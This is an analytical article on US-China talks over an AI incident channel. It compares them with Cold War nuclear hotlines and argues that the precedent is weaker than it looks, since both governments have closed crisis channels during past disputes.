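People who see promise in the talks can point to the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and a year later they agreed to the first limits on their missiles.

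AI talks could grow in a similar way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

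The Cold War precedent is weaker than it looks. The missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up the direct link and agreeing to the test ban, so the link did not cause the treaties. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The link also did not stop the arms race, and the two countries' combined nuclear stockpiles roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

China and the United States have a poor record of keeping crisis channels open. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that either side can close during a dispute may be unavailable when it is most needed.

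The governments' actions so far fit the sceptical reading better. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and the incident channel had no published procedure two months after the summit. Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip controls. But two months is a short time for diplomacy, and the Soviet and American governments took eight years to get from their direct link to an agreement on reporting accidents. A similar delay would be a problem for AI because frontier models change every few months.

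A channel would still be worth having if both countries kept racing, because racing makes accidents more likely. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Naming an office on each side and publishing a list of incidents to report would be better evidence of serious intent than another statement about human control.
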